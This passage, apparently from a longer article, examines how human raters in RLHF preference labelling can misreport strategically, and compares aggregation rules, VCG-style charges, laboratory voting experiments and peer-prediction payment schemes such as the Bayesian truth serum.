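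If all three raters preferred longer responses, the model would have to choose them every time. No finite weight would achieve this, but the developer could get as close as they like by increasing the weight.

Pooled training gives the same result as the purpose-built model if raters always pick the answer they prefer. But the purpose-built model uses only the direction of each rater's preferences, so raters who sometimes pick the other answer can't gain by hiding that they do. The developer still has to know roughly which questions users will ask.

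### What random dictatorship costs

The worst case for random dictatorship, mentioned earlier, occurs when strong preferences cancel out in the total, leaving only a weak shared one. Suppose one of five raters values a joke at 4, the other four value it at −1 each, and all five value cited sources at 0.1. On one question, the chatbot must choose between a response with both a joke and sources and one with neither. On another, it must choose between a response with only a joke and one with only sources.

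The rater who likes jokes picks the joke both times, and the other four avoid it both times. Whichever rater random dictatorship picks, the chatbot cites sources on exactly one of the two questions, which is no better on average than tossing a coin. The raters' values for a joke add up to zero, so the best chatbot would ignore jokes and cite sources both times. The general proof uses the same construction and shows that a developer can't avoid the problem by changing the lottery's probabilities.

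This result is less bad than it sounds because the loss is a share of the best possible total, which is small in the example because it comes only from sources that nobody cares much about. The proof makes the loss unlimited by making the shared preference weaker and weaker, which drives the best total towards zero. The 1/k guarantee doesn't apply because some responses have a negative value.

For the four sets of real choices mentioned earlier, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* compares an equal-chance lottery with the model that would be best in total, counting only the improvement over answering at random.

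| Choices | Who made them | Average split | Share of the best welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | People who made about 400 choices each | 83–17 | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot response is better | 2,387 people from Community Alignment | 80–20 | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 19 people involved in a food rescue programme | 76–24 | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should hit | Moral Machine visitors with 100 to 500 answers | about 70–30 | 41.8% |

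If every rater cared equally about every question and every question had the average vote split, the losses would range from 34% for kidneys to 59% for cars. The estimated losses are lower, probably because most of the achievable benefit comes from questions with lopsided votes, where the lottery usually picks someone from the majority.

The 41.8% loss for self-driving cars is the least reliable figure. In a sample of 200 people, the fitted weights correctly predicted 87.8% of held-back choices for kidneys but only 60.1% for cars. The predictions for cars were also so overconfident that they did worse than giving every choice a 50% chance (a log loss of 1.005, against 0.693). Errors in the weights look like disagreement between people, so the true loss may be lower.

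A project would have these losses even if every rater were honest. In the two-rater example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the lie lowered total welfare by 25%. Random dictatorship would lower total welfare by about as much on Community Alignment even if nobody lied. It does spread the benefits more evenly. When people's choices were nearly deterministic, individual welfare varied less under random dictatorship than under pooled training or the model with the highest total welfare. Some people still did worse than they would have with random answers.

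### Why raters' weights must not depend on their labels

Random dictatorship is strategyproof whatever each rater's chance of being picked, so a developer could give experts a higher chance than crowd workers. Raters don't need to know these chances, but the developer must fix them before the labels arrive so that the labels can't change them. Many projects break this condition by giving more weight to raters whose labels seem reliable.

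In the example used earlier for Dawid and Skene's method, the three long-answer raters each match the majority on nine pairs out of ten, and the two short-answer raters each match it on five. If the project sets each rater's chance in the lottery in proportion to these matches, the short response has a 27% chance (10 in 37) of winning on each of the four pairs about length, compared with 40% if all raters had equal chances.

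Now suppose one of the short-answer raters cares about only one of those four pairs and falsely picks the long response on the other three. This rater then matches the majority on eight pairs. The short response's chance rises from 27% to 32.5% on the pair this rater cares about, and falls to 12.5% on the other three. The false labels also make the raters seem to agree more than they do.

Removing raters who often disagree with the others, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, has the same effect more crudely, because it cuts their weight to zero. A project that lets volunteers label as much as they like has a milder problem, because very active volunteers can get more weight in pooled training by labelling more, without having to lie.

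A project might safely weight raters by their answers to planted test questions if raters could recognise those questions and the project kept them out of the training data. Raters could then give the expected answers on the tests and honest ones elsewhere. But recognisable tests are poor at catching careless raters, and raters who can't tell which questions are tests have a reason to give the expected answer everywhere.

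### Charging raters for their effect on others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is a standard method in economics for making honest reporting the best choice while still selecting the option with the highest total value. The project chooses the option with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the amount by which their presence lowers everyone else's total.

In the two-rater example, if value is measured in money, response A is worth 1/2 to each rater, while response B is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2. If both are honest, A wins. Rater 1 pays nothing, because rater 2 would have got A anyway. Rater 2 pays 1/4, because rater 1 would have got B if rater 2 hadn't taken part.

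If rater 1 pretends to dislike A, B wins and rater 2 loses 1/2. Rater 1 then pays 1/2 and is left with a net benefit of 1/4, less than the 1/2 from reporting honestly. In general, a rater's benefit after the charge equals their own value plus the value everyone else reports, minus an amount the rater can't influence. Raters therefore want the result with the highest sum of their own value and others' reported values, and they get it by reporting honestly.

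Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several papers that design payments for RLHF, often by extending VCG. These papers include *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models* by Sun and co-authors (2024) and *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* by Park and co-authors (2024). Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer to avoid payments, which they call "often impractical".

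Labelling firms can't bill the raters they hire, but a firm could promise every rater the same bonus and deduct the charge from it. Raters would still have the same incentive to be honest, because the bonus before the deduction doesn't depend on their labels. The bonus would have to cover the largest charge a rater could face.

A harder problem is that VCG assumes participants care about the result, but many contractors will never use the chatbot. Raters with no stake in the result do best to avoid a charge by never changing the outcome, so the firm would be paying them to hide which response they think is better. They could do this by labelling as if indifferent or by copying what the others seem likely to say.

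The charges also require converting labels into money. Bradley-Terry scores measure how consistently a rater picks one response over another, so a careless rater with a large stake can get the same scores as a careful rater with a small stake.

A project would also have to estimate each rater's effect on everyone else, and these estimates can be very unstable. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* defines this effect as the change in one person's welfare when another person's data enters training, and compares it to a VCG charge. The researchers estimated the effects twice, each time from a random half of every person's choices. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.90 for kidneys, where people had made several hundred choices each, but 0.46 for food donations, 0.39 for chatbot responses and 0.08 for self-driving cars. A rater's total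 effect on everyone might be steadier than these figures for pairs of people, but a firm would struggle to defend deductions based on such estimates.

Even accurate charges can fall on honest people with unusual views. In the example, rater 2 tells the truth and still pays 1/4, while rater 1 pays nothing. The problem gets worse if the project also guarantees everyone a minimum level of welfare. When the researchers limited each person's loss to 5% of the most they could gain, a small group of people whose limits were binding accounted for almost all the effects on others. A project that combined such a guarantee with VCG charges would mostly charge the people the guarantee was meant to protect.

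The same paper describes a way to make people give up influence instead of money. The developer sets a limit on how much the rest of the population may lose because of each person, and people who reach the limit have less relative influence on the final model. The paper doesn't prove that this stops raters from misreporting.

VCG charges seem better suited to paying customers than to hired raters. Companies sharing the cost of training a model would have a stake in the result and a budget, and they would expect to pay. Research has moved partly in this direction. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), another payment paper that Kleine Buening and colleagues cite, concerns a market whose participants already pay for influence.

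### Adjusting raters' weights over time

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward honesty with future influence. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, raters give feedback one after another and the system combines it as a weighted average. Over time, the system identifies the most accurate rater and adjusts the weights to give raters a reason to be truthful.

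Weighting raters based on what they report doesn't satisfy the condition for random dictatorship. Its appeal is that a rater who exaggerates now may have less influence later. This discourages exaggeration only if the rater expects to keep labelling and cares about later results. Raters have no future influence to lose in the last round, and contractors who move between projects may treat every round as the last.

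The system also needs a standard of accuracy. Later evidence can show which raters were right about whether an answer is factually correct, but not about whether a necklace recommendation should be long or short. A system that used the majority as its standard would penalise minority tastes, as reliability weighting does.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also point out that Hao and Duan's raters try to influence the estimated scores, whereas real raters probably care about what the chatbot does. A change in the scores doesn't always change the chatbot's behaviour, so raters who care about behaviour would exaggerate when they expect a close result and have little reason to do so otherwise.

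## Laboratory experiments with voters who know the rule

Proofs about aggregation rules describe what raters would report if they calculated which report served them best. Economists have tested whether people actually do this by running small elections in which the experimenter sets each voter's preferences through payments that depend on which option wins. In one of these elections, a participant learns that she will earn €0.60 if option A wins, €0.48 if D wins, €0.36 if C wins and €0.24 if B wins. Her real order of preference is therefore A, D, C, B, and if she ranks D first, the experimenter knows that she has misreported it. Preferences set this way are called induced preferences, and they give experimenters a record of what people really want, which labelling projects lack.

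The participants also know the rule, because the instructions explain how the experimenter will combine the votes. They vote in private and receive their earnings in cash. Experimenters can see that a ballot is false but not why, since the participant may be voting strategically, confused or bored. To tell these apart, experimenters check whether the false ballot could have raised the participant's pay.

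### Splitting a budget by mean or median

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had 120 participants, mainly students in Karlsruhe, vote in groups of five on how to split 100 units of money between three public projects. Each participant had an ideal split, such as 20, 20 and 60 units, and earned more the closer the result was to it. An exact match paid €2.00, while a result 30 units off, adding up the differences on all three projects, paid €0.32.

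Half of the groups used the mean of the five proposals. The others used each project's median, but three medians don't always add up to 100, so the researchers scaled them proportionally. For example, medians of 20, 50 and 20 became about 22, 56 and 22.

The researchers created four patterns of ideal splits, and each group voted on three of them. For each pattern, the group voted five times with participants knowing only their own ideals, then three times with participants knowing everyone's. Participants saw the result after every vote but not one another's proposals.

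For each pattern and rule, the researchers worked out an equilibrium, meaning a set of votes from which no participant could gain by changing only their own. The four patterns have 20 roles in total. In equilibrium, 18 of them exaggerate as far as possible under the mean, putting all 100 units on one project, while 18 vote honestly under the median. Both equilibria produce the same split in every pattern, so participants would earn the same under either rule if everyone followed the theory.

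| | Mean | Scaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that stated the true ideal | 6% | 19% |
| Votes that matched the equilibrium exactly | 36% | 17% |
| Votes that were a best response to the previous round's votes | 47% | – |
| Votes that were a best response if everyone else was honest | – | 60% |
| Average pay per participant per round | €0.33 | €0.39 |

Participants quickly stopped voting honestly under the mean rule. Among those who knew only their own ideals, 21% voted honestly in the first round and 2% in the fifth. Nearly half of all votes under the mean were at or close to the equilibrium.

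Participants gained very little money by exaggerating. In one pattern, the five participants' ideal splits are (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). If all five are honest, the mean is about (23, 23, 54). The participant who wants 85 units for the third project can raise its share from 54 to 57 by asking for 100, which increases that participant's pay by about one cent. Participants evidently learned to exaggerate easily, perhaps because under the mean it nearly always moves the result in the direction the voter wants.

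Participants did worse when the best exaggeration was less obvious. In another pattern, one participant's ideal was (30, 15, 55), but the others were already pushing the third project up to 60. In equilibrium, this participant would put everything on the first project and nothing on the third, even though they most wanted to fund the third. Only 11% of votes in this pattern matched the equilibrium, although 28% were a best response to the previous round.

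### False votes that change nothing

Under the median, four votes in five were false, even though an honest vote would usually have served the voter just as well. Rollmann's *Voting over Resource Allocation*, the thesis behind the experiment, gives the example of a volleyball team dividing €100 between two projects, balls and jerseys. The three members want to spend €25, €40 and €65 on balls, so the median is €40. If the first member says €10 and the last says €70, the median is still €40, so neither gains or loses by lying.

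About 43% of the votes under the scaled median were false but as good for the voter as any other vote if everyone else was honest. Another 40% were not best responses to honest voting, so these participants risked a worse result for themselves.

Participants voted honestly more often when their vote mattered more. In each pattern, one role had the most influence over the result. When the ideals were displayed, participants in this role voted honestly 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the others. Displaying the ideals also seemed to make honest votes rarer under the mean and more common under the median (24%, against 16% when participants knew only their own ideals), although the difference under the median is statistically weak.

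Scaling the medians creates a few opportunities to gain by lying, but nobody used them. In the pattern above, honest votes give medians of 10, 10 and 60, which scale up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. The first participant, whose ideal is (20, 20, 60), earns €0.32 from this. If this participant claims to want (35, 35, 30), the medians become 10, 10 and 30, which add up to only 50. Scaling then doubles them to the participant's exact ideal, which earns €2.00. The gain was more than a hundred times larger than the one cent that others earned by exaggerating under the mean, but the lie was much harder to find, because the participant would have to ask for half as much as they wanted for their favourite project and anticipate the effect of the scaling.

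However, the complexity of the scaled median doesn't explain the false votes. Block's 2014 doctoral thesis compared the mean with the ordinary median in a single dimension, where the median needs no scaling and is strategyproof. According to Puppe and Rollmann, many of Block's voters who couldn't influence the result also voted falsely, even though voting honestly was one of their best options.

Some of Puppe and Rollmann's participants said in a questionnaire that they had "tried to irritate the others" while the ideals were hidden. Others had accepted a lower payoff in one round, hoping to mislead the group and earn more in the next.

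A strategyproof rule gives raters no reason to lie, but it gives them a reason to be honest only when their report might decide the result. A labelling project that uses a median can still get a good result from false reports, as long as raters stay on the correct side of the median. But a developer who later reused those reports to study disagreement, or to estimate how reliable each rater is, could be badly misled.

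### Which rule left participants better off

Participants earned about 18% more under the scaled median than under the mean. The gap was larger when they knew one another's ideals (€0.43 against €0.34) than when they didn't (€0.37 against €0.33). When they knew the ideals, 89% of results under the median were efficient, compared with 65% under the mean. A result is efficient if no other split would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

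Part of this advantage probably comes from the pay scheme, in which an exact match earned far more than a near miss. A median often lands exactly on one participant's ideal, which a mean rarely does. When the researchers instead measured how far the results were from everyone's ideals, the median still did better, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Puppe and Rollmann caution that the welfare comparison depends on the voters' preferences and on the patterns they chose.

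### One number, with and without trimming

In Marchese and Montefiori (2011), *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, participants with induced preferences voted on how much of a public good to provide, and the mean of their votes set the amount. The results fell between what honest voting and fully strategic voting would have produced. Voters also exaggerate under the mean when they choose a single number, though less than theory predicts.

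*Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023) showed by proof and experiment that discarding extreme votes doesn't stop voters from exaggerating unless the trimming is so heavy that the rule is nearly a median. In the 2019 working paper that preceded it, *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, they also found that trimming makes the result more extreme and brings it closer to what the median voter wants.

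An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose five raters want a chatbot's caution set at 2, 3, 9, 9 and 10 out of 10. If the project averages all the reports, the first two raters report 0 and the others report 10, so the result is 6. If it drops the highest and lowest reports first, the raters have no reason to stop exaggerating, and the remaining reports of 0, 10 and 10 average 6.7. Trimming removes one of the two low reports and one of the three high ones, so the smaller side loses a larger share of its influence. The median of honest reports would be 9.

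### Borda elections with a compromise candidate

Rules for ranking options also give voters a reason to misreport. The Borda count is the most relevant here because pooled training ranks outputs in the same order as it does. In *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, Granic (2016) had each of 336 participants in Konstanz vote in 24 elections, excluding students with basic knowledge of game theory or voting theory. In each election, seven people voted on four options, and each option paid them a different amount.

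| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | D | C | B |
| 3 | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | C | D | A | B |

A voter's first choice was worth €0.60, and each step down the ranking was worth €0.12 less. D is every voter's second choice and the majority winner. B has the most first-choice supporters but loses to each of the others head-to-head.

Different groups used different rules. Under plurality voting, each participant voted for one option. Under approval voting, they could vote for as many as they liked. Under the Borda count, they gave 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to the four options. Each group voted eight times before the experimenter formed new groups, and its members saw the results of earlier votes. Half of the groups also knew everyone's preferences.

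More than half of the Borda ballots were false.

| Borda ballot | Preferences known | Preferences unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere ranking | 42.0% | 46.5% |
| Favourite first, least-liked option not last | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| Favourite second | 25.1% | 18.7% |
| Favourite first, least-liked last, middle two swapped | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| Other | 6.5% | 3.5% |

The ballots in the second row are mostly cases of burying, and 57% of them gave D no points. Most voters in the third row compromised by putting D above their favourite, usually when an option they disliked was close to winning.

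Only 6 of the 112 Borda participants voted sincerely in more than 20 of their 24 elections. Sixty participants gave D zero points in some elections and ranked it above their favourite in others. They seem to have changed tactics as the contest changed. For example, the three voters who liked B best were more likely to bury a rival after an election that B had won.

Despite all these false ballots, D won most of the Borda elections.

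| Rule | D wins, preferences known | D wins, preferences unknown | B wins, preferences known | B wins, preferences unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 73% | 72% | 7% | 9% |
| Approval voting | 75% | 62% | 17% | 24% |
| Plurality voting | 54% | 9% | 35% | 47% |

Granic attributes this to the two kinds of false ballot cancelling each other out. A voter who compromises on D gives it one point more than an honest ballot would, and a voter who falsely ranks it last gives it two points fewer. At the average rates in these elections, compromising added about 0.21 points per ballot to D's total and putting D last removed about 0.26, a net loss of roughly a third of a point over seven ballots. If everyone had voted honestly, D would have beaten the runner-up, C, by 14 points to 11.

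Misreporting still did damage under the Borda count. Honest voters would have elected D every time, so the false ballots contributed to D losing more than a quarter of the elections. Under plurality voting, misreporting could help the majority. Honest voters would have elected B, the majority's worst result, because the other four votes would have split between A and C. The majority could avoid B only if some of its members abandoned their favourites. Groups that didn't know one another's preferences rarely chose D under plurality voting, because nobody ranked it first and so few people voted for it.

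The Borda result also depends on voters having an obvious compromise. Everyone liked D second best, so voters who gave up on their favourite nearly always switched to D. But in the earlier colour example, burying and compromising both give extra points to green, so neither offsets the other.

Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared the same three rules. Participants voted sincerely and chose best responses most often under plurality voting. They did each least often under the Borda count, so they misreported often but not especially well.

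### Knowing what the others will do

A voter who wants to bury a rival needs to predict the other ballots. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested how much being able to predict them matters by giving one voter in a committee of three more information than the other two. The committee used a Borda count with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points.

The informed voter ranks the options a, b, c, d. The other two rank them b, a, c, d and c, b, a, d. Honest ballots elect b, but the informed voter can get option a elected by ranking b last.

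| Option | Points if all are honest | Points if the informed voter ranks b last | Points if the informed voter ranks b first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| b | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| c | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| d | 3 | 5 | 3 |

This voter earned €4.20 if a won, €2.70 if b won, €0.90 if c won and nothing if d won. In half of the sessions, the informed voter knew the other two voters' preferences but not their ballots. In the rest, the informed voter saw those ballots before voting.

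When informed voters saw the ballots and could improve the result, they did so about half the time (50% and 52% in the two versions of the experiment). When they knew only the preferences, they tried to do so in 11% and 17% of cases. Each version had only 36 informed decisions of each kind, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large in both versions.

Informed voters who knew only the other voters' preferences also often misreported. Of their 72 ballots, 17 were honest and 10 were attempts to make option a win. Another 34 ranked b first, misreporting in favour of the option that was going to win anyway. One voter explained that b was already getting many points from the others and that they wanted to avoid ending up with their third or fourth choice. Kube and Puppe call this "satisficing", or aiming for an acceptable result instead of the best one.

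The informed voters' caution was reasonable. If the informed voter buries b, a leads b and c by only one point, and one unexpected ballot can elect c. Burying risks losing €1.80 to gain €1.50, so it pays only if a wins at least about 55% of the time (assuming that c wins otherwise). The uninformed voters were honest about 75% of the time, so both would be honest in only about 56% of cases. The informed voters could not have known this rate, but they were right that the gamble was close.

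A quarter of the uninformed voters misreported even though they had no information to guide them. To test whether these voters were trying to frustrate a better-informed opponent, Kube and Puppe ran another 32 committees in which everyone knew that nobody had extra information. The two voters in the uninformed roles were honest at almost the same rate, 73%. Several participants' answers suggested instead that people who had travelled to an experiment felt they should do more than copy out the preferences on their screen.

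In the same follow-up, 81% of participants in the previously informed role voted honestly when they had no information, compared with 31% when they had it. Information therefore accounts for most of the false ballots in that role. But some participants voted falsely even when they couldn't work out which ballot would help them, so a false ballot is not necessarily strategic.

Kube and Puppe also changed the payments so that either a or b paid everyone the same amount, in case concern for fairness was keeping informed voters from misreporting. This made no clear difference.

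They suggest that the 50% rate is an upper limit on how often people would manipulate real elections, because the last voter in a committee of three, who can see the other ballots, has the easiest possible task. That seems too strong, because each participant played the informed role only once and saw no results until the end of the experiment, and so could not learn from experience. Granic's voters had eight rounds with the same group and cast false Borda ballots more than half the time, though not all of those ballots helped them.

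Repetition probably also explains an apparent conflict between the two experiments. Granic found that telling voters everyone's preferences barely changed how often they misreported under the Borda count, whereas Kube and Puppe found that informed voters were far less honest than uninformed ones. Granic incorrectly cites Kube and Puppe as having found the same result. Granic's uninformed voters soon learned something about the others' preferences because they saw how many points each option had received in earlier rounds, information that Kube and Puppe's uninformed voters never got.

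### From voters to raters

Laboratory voters have far more influence than most raters, since one voter out of five can move a mean by up to 20 points on a 100-point scale. Only a few people judge each pair in *Reward Lightning* and HelpSteer3-Preference, so each rater has similar influence over that pair's label, but the label is only one of thousands used to train the reward model.

A rival is also harder to spot among thousands of responses than on a list of four options. In the budget experiment, participants readily exaggerated when the best vote was close to their ideal, but missed a much more profitable lie that required several steps. A rater who wanted to bury a rival through a reward model would need at least as many steps. Exaggerating one's own preference takes only one, so I would expect exaggeration, rather than burying, to persist outside the laboratory.

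Induced preferences may make lying easier. A participant who ranks D above A is only misstating a number on a screen and is unlikely to feel dishonest, whereas a rater who marks a harmful response as harmless has to contradict their own opinion. Rollmann also ran a vote outside the laboratory, in which people decided how to split a donation between two projects on a university campus. These voters had their own preferences and voted strategically much less than the laboratory results would suggest. However, laboratory voters were competing over cents, and some raters have much more at stake.

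The other large difference between these experiments and preference labeling is feedback. Honest voting under the mean rule fell from 21% to 2% in five rounds because participants could compare each result with what they wanted. Raters rarely learn how their labels changed a model, and any change comes weeks or months later, combined with the effects of other raters' labels.

However, raters sometimes learn what the others think, as in the projects mentioned earlier whose annotators discuss their labels. A rater who hears two colleagues' labels before giving the last one is in much the same position as Kube and Puppe's best-informed voters.

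## Experiments with raters paid for agreeing with one another

Raters who don't care how a model turns out can still misreport to pass agreement checks and keep their pay or job. Researchers have mostly studied a simpler version of this incentive, in which people's pay depends directly on how their answers compare with other people's.

### Why matching pays

Suppose a project pays a rater $1 whenever their label matches that of another rater picked at random. A rater who privately prefers response A but thinks 70% of the others will pick B expects to earn $0.30 for labelling A and $0.70 for labelling B, so honesty costs them $0.40 per pair. Adding more raters reduces each rater's influence on the model but doesn't reduce this cost.

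*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can check. It describes simply paying raters for matching answers as a game of guessing the majority opinion. Such payment can lead raters to hide what they know as well as what they prefer. For example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photo but doubts that others will can expect to earn more by writing "lynx".

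Raters who prefer A may overestimate how many others do, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. A rater who wrongly believes that most people share their taste will label honestly even if paid only for matching other raters. Raters who know or suspect that their preference is unusual have an incentive to lie.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction tries to fix this by adjusting the payments. It relies on how a person's own observation changes what they should expect others to have seen. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested a version of it with a Halloween story. Several children visit the same house, which is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and the rest of the candy is gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each child based on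 how their claim compares with another child's.

| | Other child claims M&M's | Other child claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Child claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Child claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

The expected payment for a claim is:

P(other claims M&M's) × payment in that case + P(other claims gummy bears) × payment in that case

A child who gets M&M's has reason to think the house is the generous type, so the chance that another child also got M&M's is 59%. If the other child is honest, the first child earns 0.59 × $1.50 + 0.41 × $0.10, or about $0.92, on average by telling the truth and $0.67 by lying. A child who gets gummy bears earns $0.90 on average by telling the truth and $0.57 by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium.

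The designer needs the probabilities to set the payments. That is easy with invented candy but much harder with chatbot responses, because the designer would have to know, before collecting the labels, how strongly one rater's preference predicts another's.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, published a scheme in 2004 that doesn't need those probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Their score has two parts:

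score = ln(actual share giving the same answer / average predicted share) + sum over all answers of [actual share × ln(own predicted share / actual share)]

The first part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, based on the geometric mean of their predictions. The second part rewards accurate predictions and has a maximum of zero. The designer can give the second part more or less weight.

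Suppose everyone predicts that 30% of raters will choose A and 70% will choose B, but 40% choose A. Raters who chose A get ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.29, for their answer, and those who chose B get ln(0.60/0.70), or −0.15. Everyone loses 0.02 for the inaccurate prediction. In total, raters in the minority score 0.27 and those in the majority score −0.18.

Raters expect to score higher by answering honestly because they treat their own taste as evidence about other people's. If raters who prefer A expect 40% to agree with them, while raters who prefer B expect only 20% to choose A, then those who prefer A expect their answer to be more common than the average prediction. But if everyone correctly predicts a 60–40 split, both answers score zero, and a rater who knows they are in the minority has no incentive either to lie or to be honest.

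Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that the original scheme's guarantee requires very many people to answer each question, but preference datasets typically have one to five labels per pair. Raters would also have to supply a prediction with every label, and Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, doubt that people can reason well enough about probabilities for this to work.

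### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh use each person's answers on several tasks instead of asking for predictions. Two people judge whether the same item is good or bad, and each also judges other items that the other person doesn't see. The payment is:

payment = (1 if they agree on the shared item, otherwise 0) − chance agreement

chance agreement = (first person's share of "good" × second person's share of "good") + (first person's share of "bad" × second person's share of "bad")

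The shares come from each person's other items. Suppose one person called 70% of their other items good and the other called 60% of theirs good. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54. If they agree on the shared item, each earns 0.46, and if they disagree, each loses 0.54. Two people who call everything good always agree, but their chance agreement is 1, so they earn nothing.

Paying raters for agreement works less well on a scale such as −3 to +3. Shnayder and colleagues proved that the natural extension of this rule to more than two answers makes honesty the best-paid strategy only if one rater giving an answer makes every other answer less likely from the other rater. Preference scales probably do not meet this condition, because a rater who thinks B is slightly better has reason to expect more labels of "better" as well. Grades that students gave one another on a large online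 course platform did not meet it. Shnayder and colleagues propose paying for any two answers that tend to occur together, not just identical ones. Under this rule, no joint strategy pays more than honesty, though some may pay as much.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, adapted the idea to pairwise comparisons and name RLHF as a use for it. Rater 1 compares responses X and Y, rater 2 compares Z and Y, and rater 3 compares Z and X. A label counts as +1 if the first response in the pair wins and −1 if it loses. Rater 1 earns:

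payment = (label 1 × label 2) − (label 1 × label 3)

If X is better than Y, then Z will probably beat Y and lose to X. In that case, rater 1 earns 1 × 1 − 1 × (−1) = 2 for an honest label and −2 for a false one. Chen and colleagues calculated what the rule would pay on existing data about people's tastes in sushi and music, and found that honest answers would have earned more than false ones. The people in those datasets weren't paid under this rule, so the results don't show how raters would respond to it.

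### Where the guarantees stop

Subtracting chance agreement doesn't protect a rater who knows that their taste is consistently unusual. Of the five necklace raters, three like long responses and two like short ones. Suppose the project shows the long response first half of the time, so that each rater picks the first response half of the time and chance agreement is 0.5. A rater who likes short responses has three colleagues who like long ones and one who likes short ones. An honest label therefore earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 on average, and a false one earns 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25.

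In their proof, Dasgupta and Ghosh exclude this case by assuming that each item has a true quality and that a careful judge is right at least half the time. Chen and colleagues assume that, before comparing two items, a rater considers each equally likely to be the favourite. A rater who knows that most colleagues like long responses doesn't fit that assumption.

Raters could also agree on something other than quality. If everyone picked the longer response without reading, they would always agree and earn 0.5 per pair. Raters who read carefully and each spot the better response 80% of the time would agree on only 68% of pairs and earn 0.18. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this general weakness, which other researchers raised, and discuss checking a random fraction of answers against the truth, but matters of taste have no true answer to check against.

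### When everyone gives the same answer

If all the children in the Halloween game always claim M&M's, each earns $1.50 per round, compared with an average of $0.91 if all are honest. A child who deviates earns $0.30, so no child has a reason to deviate. This is called an uninformative equilibrium because nobody can learn anything about the candy from the claims. A payment rule can make such equilibria less profitable, but it can't remove them all if it compares people's answers only with one another.

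Shnayder and colleagues worry that such payments might lead otherwise honest people to misreport. Gao and colleagues tested this with 1,988 US workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who played 861 games. After completing an 11-page tutorial and passing a quiz, the workers played 20 rounds (30 in one version) with the same group, seeing a summary of the others' claims after each round. They received $1.00 plus their average payment per round. Because the experimenters knew which candy each player had received, they could tell which claims were false.

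Four versions of the experiment used different payment rules. In a fifth, each player got $0.90 per round whatever they claimed. The researchers used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from the sequence of claims and then checked which equilibrium, if any, each group had reached by the end.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Actual average pay | Groups that settled on an uninformative pattern | Groups that settled on honesty |
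|---|---|---|---|---|
| The table above, three players | $0.91 | $1.13 | 46% (all M&M's) | at most 5% |
| $1.50 for any match, $0.10 otherwise, three players | $0.98 | $1.05 | 36% (all gummy bears) | under 4% |
| Four players, with a gain for breaking unanimity | $0.90 | $0.87 | under 5% (three against one) | none |
| Four players, with low pay for unanimity | $0.50 | $0.57 | under 2% (all M&M's) | none |

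The second rule simply pays players for agreeing, and its results are the most relevant to labelling. Groups were paid the same for agreeing unanimously on either candy, but they strongly preferred gummy bears, which were slightly more common overall (55%). In the exit survey, players said they deliberately coordinated on gummy bears once they realised others were more likely to have them, which is the same reasoning as that of the rater who labels B because most people will.

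The four-player rules mostly prevented unanimity but didn't make players honest. Under the third rule, 20% of players were honest throughout, and under the fourth, 16% were, compared with two thirds of those on flat pay.

That gap can't be attributed entirely to the payments. Players on flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so they had less opportunity to experiment. The instructions deliberately presented false claims as acceptable, which may have reduced honesty in every version. Identifying the candy also took no effort, but comparing two long responses does, and flat pay gives raters no reason to make that effort. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honest reporting takes about as much effort as strategic reporting, and may suit tasks where honest work takes much more.

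### Experiments in which the payments helped

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) reported better results. It tested a range of social and financial incentives on online workers who were analysing content for research. Workers answered more accurately when they were asked to think about how their peers would respond and were also given a financial incentive. The other incentives generally had weak effects. One of the financial incentives used a description of the Bayesian truth serum.

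In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so the researchers could count any claim to recognise them as false. Participants whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer invented items. Gao and colleagues also describe a survey by John and co-authors (2012), in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the survey used the truth serum. The researchers couldn't check these answers against what the psychologists had done, but few people would falsely confess to such things.

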